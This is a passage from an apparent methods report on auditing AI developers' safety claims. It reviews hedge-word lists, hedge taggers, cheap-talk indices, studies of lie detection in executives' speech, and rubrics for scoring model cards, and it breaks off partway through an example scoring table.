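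The evidence linking these rates to honesty is weak. In a sample of 35,992 reports, Loughran and McDonald examined 585 cases in which shareholders had sued the company over alleged accounting fraud. The plain rate of uncertainty words didn't predict the suits, and neither did any other word list. Accused companies used slightly *fewer* weak modals, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a separate sample, companies that used more strong modals were more likely to later disclose serious weaknesses in their accounting controls. The plain rates of uncertainty words and weak modals didn't predict these disclosures.

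Results improved when they weighted the words. The weight of word $i$ in document $j$ is

$$w_{i,j} = \frac{1 + \log(tf_{i,j})}{1 + \log(a_j)} \times \log\frac{N}{df_i}$$

where $tf_{i,j}$ is how often the word occurs in the document, $a_j$ is the document's average word count, $N$ is the number of documents and $df_i$ is the number that contain the word. The first part keeps a word that occurs a hundred times from counting a hundred times as much. The second part shrinks the weight of words that most documents share. With these weights, a higher score on the uncertainty list did go with both fraud suits and control weaknesses.

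The weighting would help with boilerplate in model cards. If every card in the collection contains "may", then $N/df_i$ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the word drops out of the score, even where it is important. A card's score also changes whenever the auditor adds other cards to the collection, so anyone who publishes weighted scores has to publish the collection too.

The lists are still in use. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) now draws on earnings calls as well as 10-Ks and records the year each word was added to or removed from a list. It is free for academic research, but commercial users need a licence. Because it contains only single words, it can't match phrases such as "to our knowledge". A list like this is a reasonable way to find hedged sentences for a person to read. It also helps in comparing versions of a policy,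 where a change from "must" to "may" matters more than either version's overall rate of hedging words.

### Taggers that read the context

"May" is a hedge in "the model may help an attacker" but gives permission in "users may download the model". A hedge tagger is a program that learns to make such distinctions from labelled sentences. Farkas and colleagues organised the best-known test of these programs in 2010, as the yearly competition of CoNLL, a language technology conference. The test drew 23 teams and used two kinds of text. Two linguists labelled the texts independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

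Linguists marked uncertain wording in two kinds of text, biology papers and Wikipedia articles. In the biology papers, they marked hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely", along with phrases like "raises the question of". In the Wikipedia articles, they marked weasel words, which give the impression of saying something important when the message is vague, misleading, evasive or ambiguous. "Some people claim" is a typical case because it doesn't identify the people. In both kinds of text, a sentence counted as uncertain if it contained at least one marked word or phrase.

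| | Biology papers | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | 5,003 | 9,634 |
| Share marked uncertain | 16% | 23% |
| Best F1 for finding uncertain sentences | 0.864 | 0.602 |
| Best F1 for finding the exact words | 0.813 | 0.365 |

The best system on biology papers found 88% of the hedged sentences, while the best on Wikipedia found only 52% of the weasel sentences. Farkas and colleagues suggest that biologists hedge in relatively simple patterns, whereas weasel wording is diverse. The labels may also be part of the problem. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) points out that some of the marked Wikipedia phrases are as specific as "certain leisure or cultural activities". Learning from such a phrase would not help a program much with a safety interview.

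The Wikipedia column should worry an auditor more, because blog posts and interviews are closer to an encyclopedia than to a biology paper, though the results section of a model card may read like one. The weasel category also includes wording that sounds confident, such as "clearly", "widely" and superlatives like "best". By that standard, "Our tests are the strictest in the industry" is weasel wording unless the company says how it compared the tests, but a search for words that express doubt would miss it.

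Systems in the competition also had to identify the span of words that each hedge covers. In one example, "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the thickening is a fact and only the diagnosis is in doubt. Safety claims often have the same structure. "The model failed all five tests, which suggests it can't help with a weapon" reports a firm result and a cautious inference, and the caution belongs with the inference. The best system reached an F1 of only 0.573 on this task, although the scoring required an exact match for both the hedge and its span.

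A newer tagger, described in *You should probably read this* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024), set a new top score on the Wikipedia sentences with a neural network that uses each word's part of speech as well as the word itself. Another, in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (2025), uses linguistic patterns to mark uncertainty in research writing. A better tagger would find more hedges, but an auditor would still have to decide which are honest.

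### Specificity and "cheap talk"

Another approach is to look for detail instead of doubt. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, did this for the promises that companies make about climate change. They started with ClimateBERT, a language model that had learned from about two million paragraphs of climate news, research abstracts and company reports. They used it to find paragraphs in annual reports that state a climate commitment or action, then to sort those paragraphs into specific and non-specific. The cheap talk index is the non-specific share:

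$$\text{cheap talk index} = \frac{\text{non-specific commitments}}{\text{all commitments}}$$

A report scores 0.625 if 25 of its 40 commitments are non-specific. An AI developer's promise that "We will work with outside experts on biological risk" would count as non-specific, and "We will publish the results of all five tests by 30 June" would count as specific.

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large companies. Between 2010 and 2020, climate commitments increased by nearly 20%, while cheap talk increased by almost 80%. The index was lower at companies that investors were pressing directly through the Climate Action 100+ campaign, and higher at companies that publicly supported the TCFD, a voluntary set of disclosure recommendations. These are correlations, and investors may have chosen those companies for other reasons. Still, the TCFD result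 is a reason not to assume that an AI developer makes specific statements because it has signed a voluntary pledge.

It matters more whether companies that make vague promises also perform poorly. Bingler and colleagues' regressions support their conclusion that "cheap talkers increase emissions more" only for 2017 to 2020. Over 2010 to 2020 as a whole, they found no significant relationship between their cheap talk index and emissions growth. Even the 2017 to 2020 result doesn't show that any particular vague company is failing to act.

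The classifier is also less precise than the index makes it look. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, retested it along with many other climate tools. The best model they trained to separate specific from non-specific paragraphs had a macro-F1 of 0.775. A simple program using only word frequencies scored 0.724, and GPT-4o-mini, given only instructions, scored 0.716. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, so these differences could be due to chance. If these classifiers rely mostly on word frequencies, one trained on climate reports will probably do worse on model cards, which use different words.

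Specificity is also hard to define. Bingler and colleagues have described specific commitments as numerical and quantifiable, but the definition that Calamai and colleagues report for the labelled data also includes clear, tangible details about a company's actions, with or without a number. Calamai and colleagues give the example of an investment firm that uses "proprietary 'red lines'" to exclude the worst companies. The firm describes a real procedure without saying where the lines are. A safety framework that mentions risk thresholds but doesn't define them would be just as hard to classify. An auditor should write a rule for such cases before scoring anything, and the safest rule is probably to require a number, a date or a named test.

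Later studies show that results depend heavily on how researchers add up the labels. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) reused the ClimateBERT classifiers and found that 77.6% of companies give specific, verifiable disclosures. This figure counts companies that pass a 40% cut-off, whereas the cheap talk index counts individual commitments, so it isn't directly comparable to the less favorable finding of an 80% rise in cheap talk. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) compares companies' climate talk with their emissions. One of its ratios ranges from about −8,100 to 69,700, presumably because companies say so little about climate in their presentations that the denominator is close to zero. The cheap talk index has a milder form of this problem, since a developer with only two commitments can move from 0.5 to 1 by rewording one.

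The closest successor for AI is *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026), which studied 26,279 passages about AI in filings by large US companies. To count as operational, a passage had to name the company or one of its units, the technology and the application, and state that the technology was already in use, so even a detailed plan didn't qualify. The operational share fell from 25.76% in 2017–2022 to 13.45% in 2023–2025, but the number of operational passages per filing more than tripled because the companies wrote so much more about AI overall. A developer could also publish more concrete facts about safety every year while its share of vague statements rises, so an auditor should report the counts along with the share.

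Karasan also corrected the language model's totals using 1,000 passages with human-reviewed labels. He had used the same passages to help refine the model's instructions, so he warns that its measured accuracy is probably too high. His categories would suit safety statements well, because "we test for this", "we are testing for this" and "we plan to test for this" are easy to confuse in a long document.

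### Four questions for a hedged claim

None of these tools can tell whether a particular hedge is honest. For that, someone has to read the claim and ask what the hedge conveys. Four questions cover most of it:

- What quantity is in doubt? "May" could refer to how often something happens, how bad it would be or whether it can happen at all.
- What is the evidence? The reader should be able to identify the test, the number of attempts and the result.
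- What is the scope? A result applies to particular versions, languages, users and kinds of attack.
- What would change the conclusion? If no result could count against a claim, the claim tells the reader nothing.

The most common hedge in model cards may well be one that fails all four. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can run and modify. Their keyword search found mentions of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in the documentation for 256 of the models, but a keyword shows only that the topic came up. They report that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone tested the model, what failures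 they saw or what kinds of attack defeat its safeguards.

The table applies the four questions to that disclaimer and to three invented sentences of the kind a developer might publish.

| Claim | Hedges | Quantity | Evidence | Scope | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model "may generate harmful content" (real) | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| "We believe the model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon." | 2 | Partly | No | No | No |
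| "The model refused about 97% of harmful requests in our tests, though results may vary." | 2 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| "The model refused 485 of 500 requests for help growing dangerous pathogens. We tested only single requests in English, so the rate may be lower in long conversations. Below 90% there, we would no longer call the safeguard adequate." | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disclaimer would be true whether the model produced harmful content every day or never, so a company could attach it to any model without running a test.

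"Unlikely to help" at least identifies an outcome, but it doesn't specify how much help would count or whether the recipient is a beginner or a trained biologist, who might need much less. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean a 1% chance and another 30%.

The claim about 97% looks much better because it has a number. But "results may vary" only sounds like a statement of scope, since the developer doesn't say what the results vary with. The developer also doesn't say whether it tried 30 requests or 3,000. If it has the records, it could easily fix the claim by answering a follow-up question.

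The last claim passes, partly because of its hedge. From "may be lower in long conversations," the reader learns where the result might fail and in which direction. If the 500 requests are a fair sample, the reader can also work out from the numbers given that the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way. The claim has as many hedges as the disclaimer, so counting hedges can't distinguish the best sentence in the table from the worst. The four questions test whether a claim has enough detail to check. Someone still has to check it, because the developer might have made up the 485.

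Model cards often put the details of a test in an appendix, so an auditor should follow the cross-references before answering "no" to a question. Interviews need a more lenient standard, because people don't talk in sentences like the last one in the table and a reporter can ask for missing details. The questions are a reading aid, and their error rate has not been measured. Two people should answer them separately, as they would when labelling answers.

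It also matters whether the speaker could have looked up the answer. Nobody knows for certain how a model will behave with millions of users, so "may" is appropriate there. But a company has records of whether five tests had finished by a certain date. In a live interview, the head of safety can reasonably say that she thinks most of them had. If the same words appear in a model card that her team spent weeks writing, the company chose not to resolve the uncertainty.

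## Inferring deception from word use

A claim can pass all four of those questions and still be false. Checking it requires records that the developer usually keeps private, so a way to detect lies from word choice would be very useful.

Larcker and Zakolyukina, who later worked with Gow on the phrase rules for non-answers, tested this idea on company executives in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012). Using executives' words, they identified deceptive earnings calls 6–16% better than a random guess. The meanings of "deceptive" and "better" here matter to anyone who wants to try the same on AI developers.

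### Four theories of how liars talk

Larcker and Zakolyukina chose which words to count with the help of four theories from psychology.

| Theory | Why lying should affect speech | What a liar should do |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Liars feel guilty and fear getting caught | Use more negative words and give short, indirect answers |
| Mental effort | Inventing a story is hard work | Give short answers with little detail, and hesitate |
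| Control | Liars avoid saying anything that would incriminate them | Stay general and add irrelevant material or, after rehearsal, speak smoothly and specifically |
| Lack of conviction | Liars are uncomfortable, or never experienced what they describe | Give short answers in general terms |

All four theories predict that liars say "I" less often, but they differ on much else about how liars speak. A liar who is struggling to invent something should hesitate and say little, whereas one who has rehearsed should speak fluently and may talk for longer. Larcker and Zakolyukina counted 19 features of speech, and for eight of them, including length, hesitations and extremely positive words, they didn't predict whether deception would raise or lower the count. *From Spin to Swindle*, a study of falsified financial text, likewise states that length "could be higher or lower in deceptive text".

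These predictions are so loose that some theory will fit almost any result. Larcker and Zakolyukina suggest that deceptive chief executives (CEOs) fit the control theory and deceptive chief financial officers (CFOs) mostly fit the emotion theory, perhaps because different sorts of people get the two jobs. They present this as speculation, and when they checked, CEOs with an accounting background didn't talk like CFOs.

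Most of the word lists came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into psychological categories. Larcker and Zakolyukina added a few of their own after reading ten transcripts they thought were likely deceptive. One new list has phrases that appeal to what the audience already knows, such as "you know" and "everybody knows". Two others separate extreme emotion words from milder ones.

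The lists of extremely negative and extremely positive words would misclassify many ordinary statements in a safety interview. The negative list includes "harm", "danger", "threat", "bias", "breach" and any word beginning with "vulnerab" or "fail", most of which safety researchers use routinely. It also includes "seriously", so the head of safety's "We take biological risk extremely seriously" would count as expressing extreme negative emotion. The positive list includes "careful" and "secure". "Awful", "tremendous" and "unbelievable" are on both lists.

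### Restatements as labels

To train a program to recognise lies, researchers need examples they know to be lies. Larcker and Zakolyukina got theirs from restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. If a company later made a serious correction to a quarter's accounts, they labelled everything its CEO and CFO had said on that quarter's earnings call as deceptive, assuming both executives had known the truth. They labelled all other calls truthful.

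They tried four definitions of "serious". The table shows how many of the 17,150 CEO calls count as deceptive under each one. The shares for the 16,032 CFO calls are almost the same.

| What came with the restatement | Deceptive CEO calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A reported weakness in accounting controls, a late filing, a change of auditor or a special notice to the regulator | 2,325 | 13.6% |
| Errors in revenue or in certain expenses, or any of the signs of irregularity in the next row | 1,627 | 9.5% |
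| The company's own mention of fraud or irregularity, an investigation, or a shareholder class action | 1,355 | 7.9% |
| A published enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleging fraud or material misstatement | 274 | 1.6% |

The calls run from September 2003 to May 2007, shortly after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act had tightened US accounting rules and led many companies to correct their accounts. Under the loosest definition, 20% of the CEO calls in 2003 counted as deceptive, but only 4% of those in 2007 did. Part of that fall is probably due to investigators having had less time to find problems in the later accounts. Some of the calls labeled "truthful" must therefore come from companies that nobody had caught yet.

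Larcker and Zakolyukina analyzed everything one executive said on one call as a single unit, which averaged about 3,100 words for a CEO and 2,150 for a CFO. They left out anyone who spoke fewer than 150 words. Such a score therefore can't identify a particular false sentence, and it is nearly meaningless for a short answer. The word cues point the wrong way in two of the head of safety's possible replies about the five tests. The honest reply began with "No", and negations are supposed to be a sign of lying. The false one, "Yes, all five, about a week before", began with a word of assent, supposedly a sign of honesty.

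### How well the words sorted the calls

The classifier is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the word counts into a probability:

$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{19} x_{19})}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{19}$ are the features, nearly all of them word counts adjusted for how much the executive said, and the $\beta$s are learned weights. Larcker and Zakolyukina divided the calls into ten parts, learned the weights from nine, tested the result on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They ran this whole procedure ten times, dividing the calls differently each time.

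They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen deceptive call a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing gets 0.5. The AUC was 0.57 for CEOs and 0.58 for CFOs with the loosest definition of deception, and 0.63 and 0.67 with the strictest. "Better than a random guess by 6–16%" is the distance between these numbers and 0.5. Even the best model would give the truthful call the higher score about a third of the time.

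An auditor's results would depend on how many calls the model flags. The next table covers the best case, CFOs under the strictest definition, where 275 of 16,032 calls are deceptive.

| Calls flagged | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring half | 72% | 51% | 2.5% | 51% |
| Highest-scoring 30% | 54% | 70% | 3.1% | 70% |
| Highest-scoring 10% | 27% | 90% | 4.7% | 89% |

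In the last row, the model correctly flags about 75 of the 275 deceptive calls, but it also flags roughly 1,530 truthful ones. Its accuracy is 89%, which is worse than the 98% it would get by flagging nothing. Precision is higher under the loosest definition, at 22%, but mainly because that definition counts many more calls as deceptive.

Misreported accounts are also hard to predict from financial figures. Larcker and Zakolyukina compared their word-based models with five that use financial figures, and the word-based models did as well or better in every comparison but one. The exception was a model that other accounting researchers had designed to predict SEC enforcement actions. It reached an AUC of 0.73 on those cases, against 0.66 for the model based on CFOs' words. Larcker and Zakolyukina call this perhaps the fairest comparison.

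They also tested whether the scores could predict share prices. Each month they formed an imaginary portfolio of the companies with the highest deception scores and held each company for three months. They calculated the portfolio's alpha, the part of its return that market movements and other standard factors don't explain. The statistically significant alphas ranged from −4% to −11% a year when the scores came from CFOs' language, but no alpha was significant when the scores came from CEOs' language.

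The CFO result is the most impressive in the study because share prices are independent of the labels, but it is weaker than it looks. The effect disappeared when Larcker and Zakolyukina weighted companies by market value, so small companies seem to have produced it. Returns were weakest under the strictest definition of deception, even though the model had sorted calls best under that definition. And nobody could have traded on the scores at the time, because training the model required knowing about restatements that companies hadn't yet made.

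### Cues that change with the analysis

Appeals to general knowledge were the strongest cue for both kinds of executive. In a CEO's call of median length, 29 extra phrases of this kind went with about double the odds of deception, but the average CEO used only about six. A more ordinary difference of eight phrases went with about 20% higher odds, which under the strictest definition would raise the probability that a call was deceptive from 1.6% to 1.9%.

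Deceptive CEOs also used extremely positive words more often and, contrary to prediction, words expressing anxiety less often. Deceptive CFOs used more negations. Hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were not associated with deception among CEOs under any definition. Among CFOs, they were associated with deception under all but the strictest definition, but so were words of certainty such as "always", which should have been less common in deceptive statements.

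Two years earlier, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2010) had released a working paper with the same title. It used only the question-and-answer part of each call and reported results 4–6% better than random, with an accuracy of 50–65%. The published version added the executives' prepared remarks. Here is how the two compare on deceptive CEOs:

| Feature of speech | 2010 working paper | 2012 published study |
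|---|---|---|
| Extremely positive words | More | More |
| Appeals to general knowledge | More | More |
| "I" and "me" | Fewer | No clear difference |
| "They" | More | Fewer, under the strictest definition only |
| Impersonal pronouns such as "it" | More | No clear difference |
| Extremely negative words | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Words of certainty | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Hesitations | Fewer | Slightly more, under one definition only |

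The reversal on hesitations comes from how the calls were transcribed. In the published data, a typical CEO call of some 2,900 words contains no "um" or "uh", and the average is one in every five calls. People hesitate far more than that when they speak, so the transcribers must have removed nearly all of the hesitations. Podcast transcripts and hearing records are often edited the same way, so an auditor who counts hesitations in them is probably measuring the transcriber's editing.

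In a further analysis in their 2012 study, Larcker and Zakolyukina compared each executive's word counts with the same person's average on earlier truthful calls, because someone who says "you know" constantly will say it whether or not he is lying. The appeal to general knowledge, their strongest cue, no longer had a significant association with deception. Two new cues appeared among CEOs: fewer self-references and more negations. For CFOs, most of the associations became weaker.

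CEOs' use of extremely positive words was linked to deception in both versions of the study and under both methods, which makes it the study's most credible cue. But AI executives are probably enthusiastic about their products most of the time, so an auditor would first need to know how a particular executive talks when telling the truth.

### What the model may have learned instead

A restatement shows that a company's accounts were wrong, but not that the CEO said anything false on the call or knew about the error. Larcker and Zakolyukina acknowledge this uncertainty. Their best evidence that the CEOs were being deceptive is that the model worked better, with an AUC 0.02 to 0.06 higher, for CEOs whose wealth depended more on the share price and who therefore had the most to gain from misreporting on purpose. This gives their assumption some support, though companies that pay in shares may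 differ from others in many ways.

The cues may also reflect the state of the company. Executives at a business with falling sales and messy accounts have different things to talk about from executives at a healthy one, and would choose different words even if all of them were honest. The word model contains nothing about a company's size, industry or results, so it can't separate this explanation from deception. The explanation is more plausible because a model trained only on scripted remarks did about as well as one trained on spontaneous answers, which Larcker and Zakolyukina had expected to be more revealing. They suggest that executives read a script in their own style, but it is at least as likely that the models detected differences in what troubled and healthy companies talk about.

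Another problem is that Larcker and Zakolyukina divided the calls at random. Misreporting usually affects several quarters, so the same executive could appear in both the training and test calls, and the model could score well by recognising that person's habits. When the study compared executives with their own past, the AUC was still 0.06 to 0.14 above chance for CEOs and 0.06 to 0.12 for CFOs, which partly answers this concern. The overall result therefore seems to be real, even though the list of cues behind it isn't stable.

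Larcker and Zakolyukina concede that heavy rehearsal would make lies very difficult to detect from language. Several investor-relations firms told them that executives sometimes prepare and rehearse answers to a range of likely questions. Witnesses before Senate committees have usually done the same.

### What laboratory studies add

In laboratory studies, researchers know who is lying because they asked some participants to lie. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which Newman and colleagues published in 2003, a word-counting program told liars from truth-tellers with 61% accuracy overall and 67% when everyone was talking about the same topic, compared with about 50% for guessing.

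Later research has found little support for the individual cues. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, summarise a meta-analysis in which self-references, negative emotion words and variety of vocabulary were unrelated to lying, although researchers had tested each at least 22 times. Self-reference is the only cue for which all four theories make the same prediction, but *Developing an 'Insider Language Index' as a composite measure* cites evidence that "I" and "we" are more common in deceitful messages. Words that draw distinctions, such as "except" and "without", were modestly related to lying. Vrij and colleagues write that liars use more of them, but the signs of their figures imply that liars use fewer, as Newman had also found.

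Checklists that score a whole statement detect deception better than single words do. One, Reality Monitoring, counts details of sight, sound, place and time, on the theory that people remember these details from real events and leave them out of invented ones. Across 40 studies, truth-tellers outscored liars by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal curve, a true account would score higher than a false one about 65% of the time, roughly the same as Larcker and Zakolyukina's best models.

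These checklists require an account of something the speaker claims to have experienced. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* defends verbal cues against researchers who have given up on them, arguing that the usual meta-analysis omits dozens of newer studies. But it also notes that most of the evidence concerns autobiographical events, not opinions or attitudes. A head of safety gives such an account when she describes the day the tests finished, but not when she explains why the company's approach is responsible. Promises differ from both because they concern future actions. In *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, which dealt with lies about future plans, truthful and deceptive answers did not differ significantly in how many specific times they mentioned.

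The experiment closest to writing a company blog post had the most discouraging result. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue in writing for a given statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. In later rounds, the researchers asked about belief both before and after the writing, in case writing the argument had changed it. The usual cues had no meaningful relationship with deception in either German or English. The researchers also tested other English deception datasets, where some cues worked weakly, but different cues worked in different datasets.

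The writers in that experiment had little at stake, and people who could go to prison may reveal more through their wording. Even so, the experiment is a reasonable model of an employee who writes a persuasive post about a safety policy she privately thinks is inadequate. Her readers would have no way to tell from the wording that she thinks so.

### Language models and trained listeners

Language models can pick up patterns that no word list contains, so they might detect deception where counting words has failed. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) trained Google's FLAN-T5 on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. The model beat earlier methods when its training included the kind of statement it was tested on, but not when it was trained on two kinds and tested on the third. What it learned was apparently specific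 to the kinds of statement it had seen.

Velutharambath and colleagues ran into the same limit. All the models they tested performed near chance on the new arguments, including some that did well on older collections of lies. Large language models called most of the texts truthful, and bigger ones had the same bias. When asked to reason step by step, they leaned towards calling texts deceptive instead. Their explanations suggest a reason for their errors, since they tended to treat factually correct statements as honest. Newer models are better at checking facts, which will help an auditor find false claims but won't help with claims whose truth depends on test records the developer hasn't published.

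Experience alone doesn't solve the problem either. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, gave excerpts from earnings calls to 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. The auditors knew that half of the companies had committed fraud, yet their accuracy on those companies was no better than 50%. The researchers argue that auditors learn over their careers to avoid false accusations, which lose them clients and budget, and so explain warning signs away.

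Auditors who were told that liars often feel negative emotions judged the fraudulent companies more accurately. They were also better at marking the sentences related to the fraud, which no word count can do. But the pool contained only five fraudulent companies, and the researchers already knew from earlier work that signs of such emotion were present in that set of calls. The instruction also might not work on a written transcript, since Larcker and Zakolyukina's deceptive CEOs used *fewer* anxious words than the honest ones.

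### Voice, and the September 2026 study

Hobson and colleagues relied on earlier work about voices. According to Alpha Architect (2012), an investment firm that summarised the research, the researchers used software to look for vocal signs of dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their words and beliefs conflict. In 1,572 earnings calls, these signs were related to later restatements for irregularities. The accuracy was 11% better than chance, about as good as models using financial data, and the relationship held after the researchers took the CEOs' words into account.

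*Lie to Me* (Chen and Zhang, September 2026), a study of voice, reported a much higher figure. Chen and Zhang analysed 1,039 earnings calls from 548 companies using two methods combined. A model judge, Kimi K2.6, answered 45 yes-or-no questions about up to eight exchanges from each call, such as whether the manager gave a number, refused to answer or changed the subject. Separately, Moshi, a model trained on spoken conversation, processed the audio of the calls' questions and answers, and Chen and Zhang trained a small network on its output.

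| What the prediction used | AUC |
|---|---|
| The judge's 45 labels | 0.55 |
| Length of the call | 0.71 |
| Sound (average of three runs) | 0.85 |
| Sound and labels together (average of three runs) | 0.89 |

Chen and Zhang report an AUC of 0.89 for predicting whether a company would tell the SEC within two years of a call that it would file a report late. An AUC that high for detecting lies or evasion would be a breakthrough. They describe their result as detecting "managerial evasiveness", but nobody listened to the calls and marked which answers were evasive. Many late filings have nothing to do with deception, and some of those in the study came so long after the call that the managers can't have known about them.

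The sound may reflect what kind of company is on the call. A small company with few accountants is presumably more likely to file late, and may also have shorter calls and worse microphones. Chen and Zhang made sure that no company appeared in both the training and test data, and the AUC fell to chance when they swapped the recordings between calls. This shows that the information is specific to each recording, but it could still come from something like a bad phone line. They also argue that the timing of the conversation matters, but the AUC was still 0.83 when they scrambled the order of the sound within each call. Averaging the sound over the whole call also did as well as a network that followed its sequence, so something fairly constant in the recording accounts for most of the result.

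The weakest result may matter more to someone scoring AI developers. The 45 questions are a serious attempt to measure evasion from text, but the answers predicted late filings hardly better than chance. Either the judge measured evasion badly, or evasive managers are not much more likely than others to file late.

### What is missing for AI developers

Larcker and Zakolyukina could measure their error rate only because thousands of companies publish accounts in a standard form and must publicly correct material errors. AI developers have no equivalent for safety claims. A developer that finds an error in its model card may edit the card, publish a new one with the next model or do nothing. Court findings and incident records could supply a few confirmed falsehoods, but far fewer than the 274 deceptive calls in the smallest CEO category.

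More labels would solve only part of the problem, because there are so few leading developers. The 2012 study drew on well over two thousand companies. With only a dozen developers, and two or three regular spokespeople at each, a program could separate "deceptive" from "truthful" statements just by learning who was speaking. Comparing each person's statements with their own past ones would avoid this, but the auditor would need a stock of earlier statements they know to be true.

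Model cards and safety frameworks are even less suitable. Larcker and Zakolyukina avoided companies' annual reports because different people write and edit the parts, probably not including the executives. A model card has the same problem. If it never uses "I", the reason is house style, and a hedge may come from a lawyer who doesn't know whether the tests had finished.

The answers in a live interview come from one person, but judging them by word use may be unfair. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, people who speak in a second language tend to give simpler and less detailed accounts, which resemble lies even when they are true. They also cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures said "I" less often, while liars from collectivist cultures said it more. A score based on how American executives speak could therefore rate an honest researcher from another country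 as less truthful.

Anyone who offers a lie score for AI developers should be able to say which statements they tested it on and how they knew which were lies. Otherwise, the score has no known error rate, and an auditor shouldn't use it even as a hint.

One idea from this research also applies to developers' statements, because it doesn't depend on a score. Liars tend to avoid details that other people could check, and Loconte and colleagues mention a study in which people who judged stories only by how detailed they were told truth from lies with 59–79% accuracy. A well-prepared spokesperson can supply false details, so their presence doesn't prove a statement true, but an interviewer can still ask for them. If the head of safety says that all five tests had finished, the interviewer can ask what date each one ended and who signed off the results. Someone can then check any dates and names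 she gives. If she gives none, she has left a direct question unanswered, and an auditor can score that from the transcript without guessing what she knew.

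## Scoring model cards and safety frameworks for what they leave out

Scorers can't ask follow-up questions of a model card, so they decide in advance what it should contain. They usually use a rubric, which lists those items and gives rules for awarding points. Researchers and nonprofits have scored most of the leading AI developers this way, and a company's score depends heavily on the rubric's design.

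### Turning a standard into items

The scorer first has to choose a standard. The developer's own policy is the hardest to dispute, because the scorer is looking for what the company itself promised. A law that lists required contents is nearly as good.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage risks from AI, applied a tougher standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and scored 12 developers' safety frameworks against them. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

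Stelling and her co-authors call their benchmark aspirational, and a company could object that no AI developer can yet meet the standards of a nuclear plant. An auditor can answer this objection without lowering the standard by citing the paper's "peer ceiling" of 54%, which combines the best score that any of the 12 developers achieved on each criterion. A developer that copied its competitors' best promises would therefore score three times the median.

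The next step is to turn the standard into items specific enough that two people would usually score them the same way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes fixing an item that wasn't specific enough. Earlier editions gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", which set a very low bar. Wan and colleagues didn't think it useful for a company to disclose that its language model was capable of "text generation". To get the point now, a company must list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

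*Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists details to report about test results, which a scorer could turn into items. One is how the developer counted refusals and unreadable answers. This can change what a result means, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may be marked as unable to answer it. The list also includes which people the developer compared the model with and under what conditions, and, if a language model graded the answers, how its grading was checked.

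Each item then needs a scale. Wan and colleagues award one point or none. Stelling and colleagues use seven levels (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%) and mark down discretionary language such as "we may consider". On security against theft of the model, Amazon got 74% for almost three pages of detail, including named encryption standards. xAI got 0% for stating that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". A finer scale records these differences but leaves more room for disagreement. Their scale defines 0% as no mention of the criterion at all, so another scorer might have given xAI 10%.

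The scale should also give credit for admitting gaps. In the transparency index, a company can earn a point by disclosing that it lacks some information and naming who holds it. If "no outside party has checked these results" scores the same as saying nothing, the scale gives a developer no reason to write it.

Finally, the scorer has to decide which documents count. *ES-Trace* (2026) audited what developers disclose about the ethical sourcing of code-writing models. It scored 26 models on the model card alone, then added the developer's documents referenced in the card's metadata, then those linked in its text, and then third-party documents. A large rise between the first and third scores would show that the developer had published the information but that a reader of the card could easily miss it.

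Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, scored only frameworks. Their first assessment had covered everything a company published, which could favour large companies that publish a lot. It was also unclear whether companies should get credit for practices described in past research. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming (attacking a model to find unforeseen problems) in a 2022 research paper, but that paper doesn't commit the company to doing it now.

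### One card, three totals

Suppose the head of safety's company has published a model card that covers three of the five biological-weapons tests its policy requires. This is the invented passage on the first test:

"Before release, we tested a near-final version of the model on 200 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. It answered 41% correctly, compared with 52% for biologists with doctorates. This is below the threshold for additional safeguards in our safety framework. We consulted outside experts throughout. As with any evaluation, our tests may not capture every risk."

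The table scores it on five items, with half a point for partial disclosure.

| Item | What earns the full point | What the passage contains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The exact version, and how it differs from the released one | "A near-final version" | 0.5 |
| Threshold | The result that would trigger more safeguards | A threshold, without its value | 0.5 |
| Result | The score, the number of questions and a comparison | All three | 1 |
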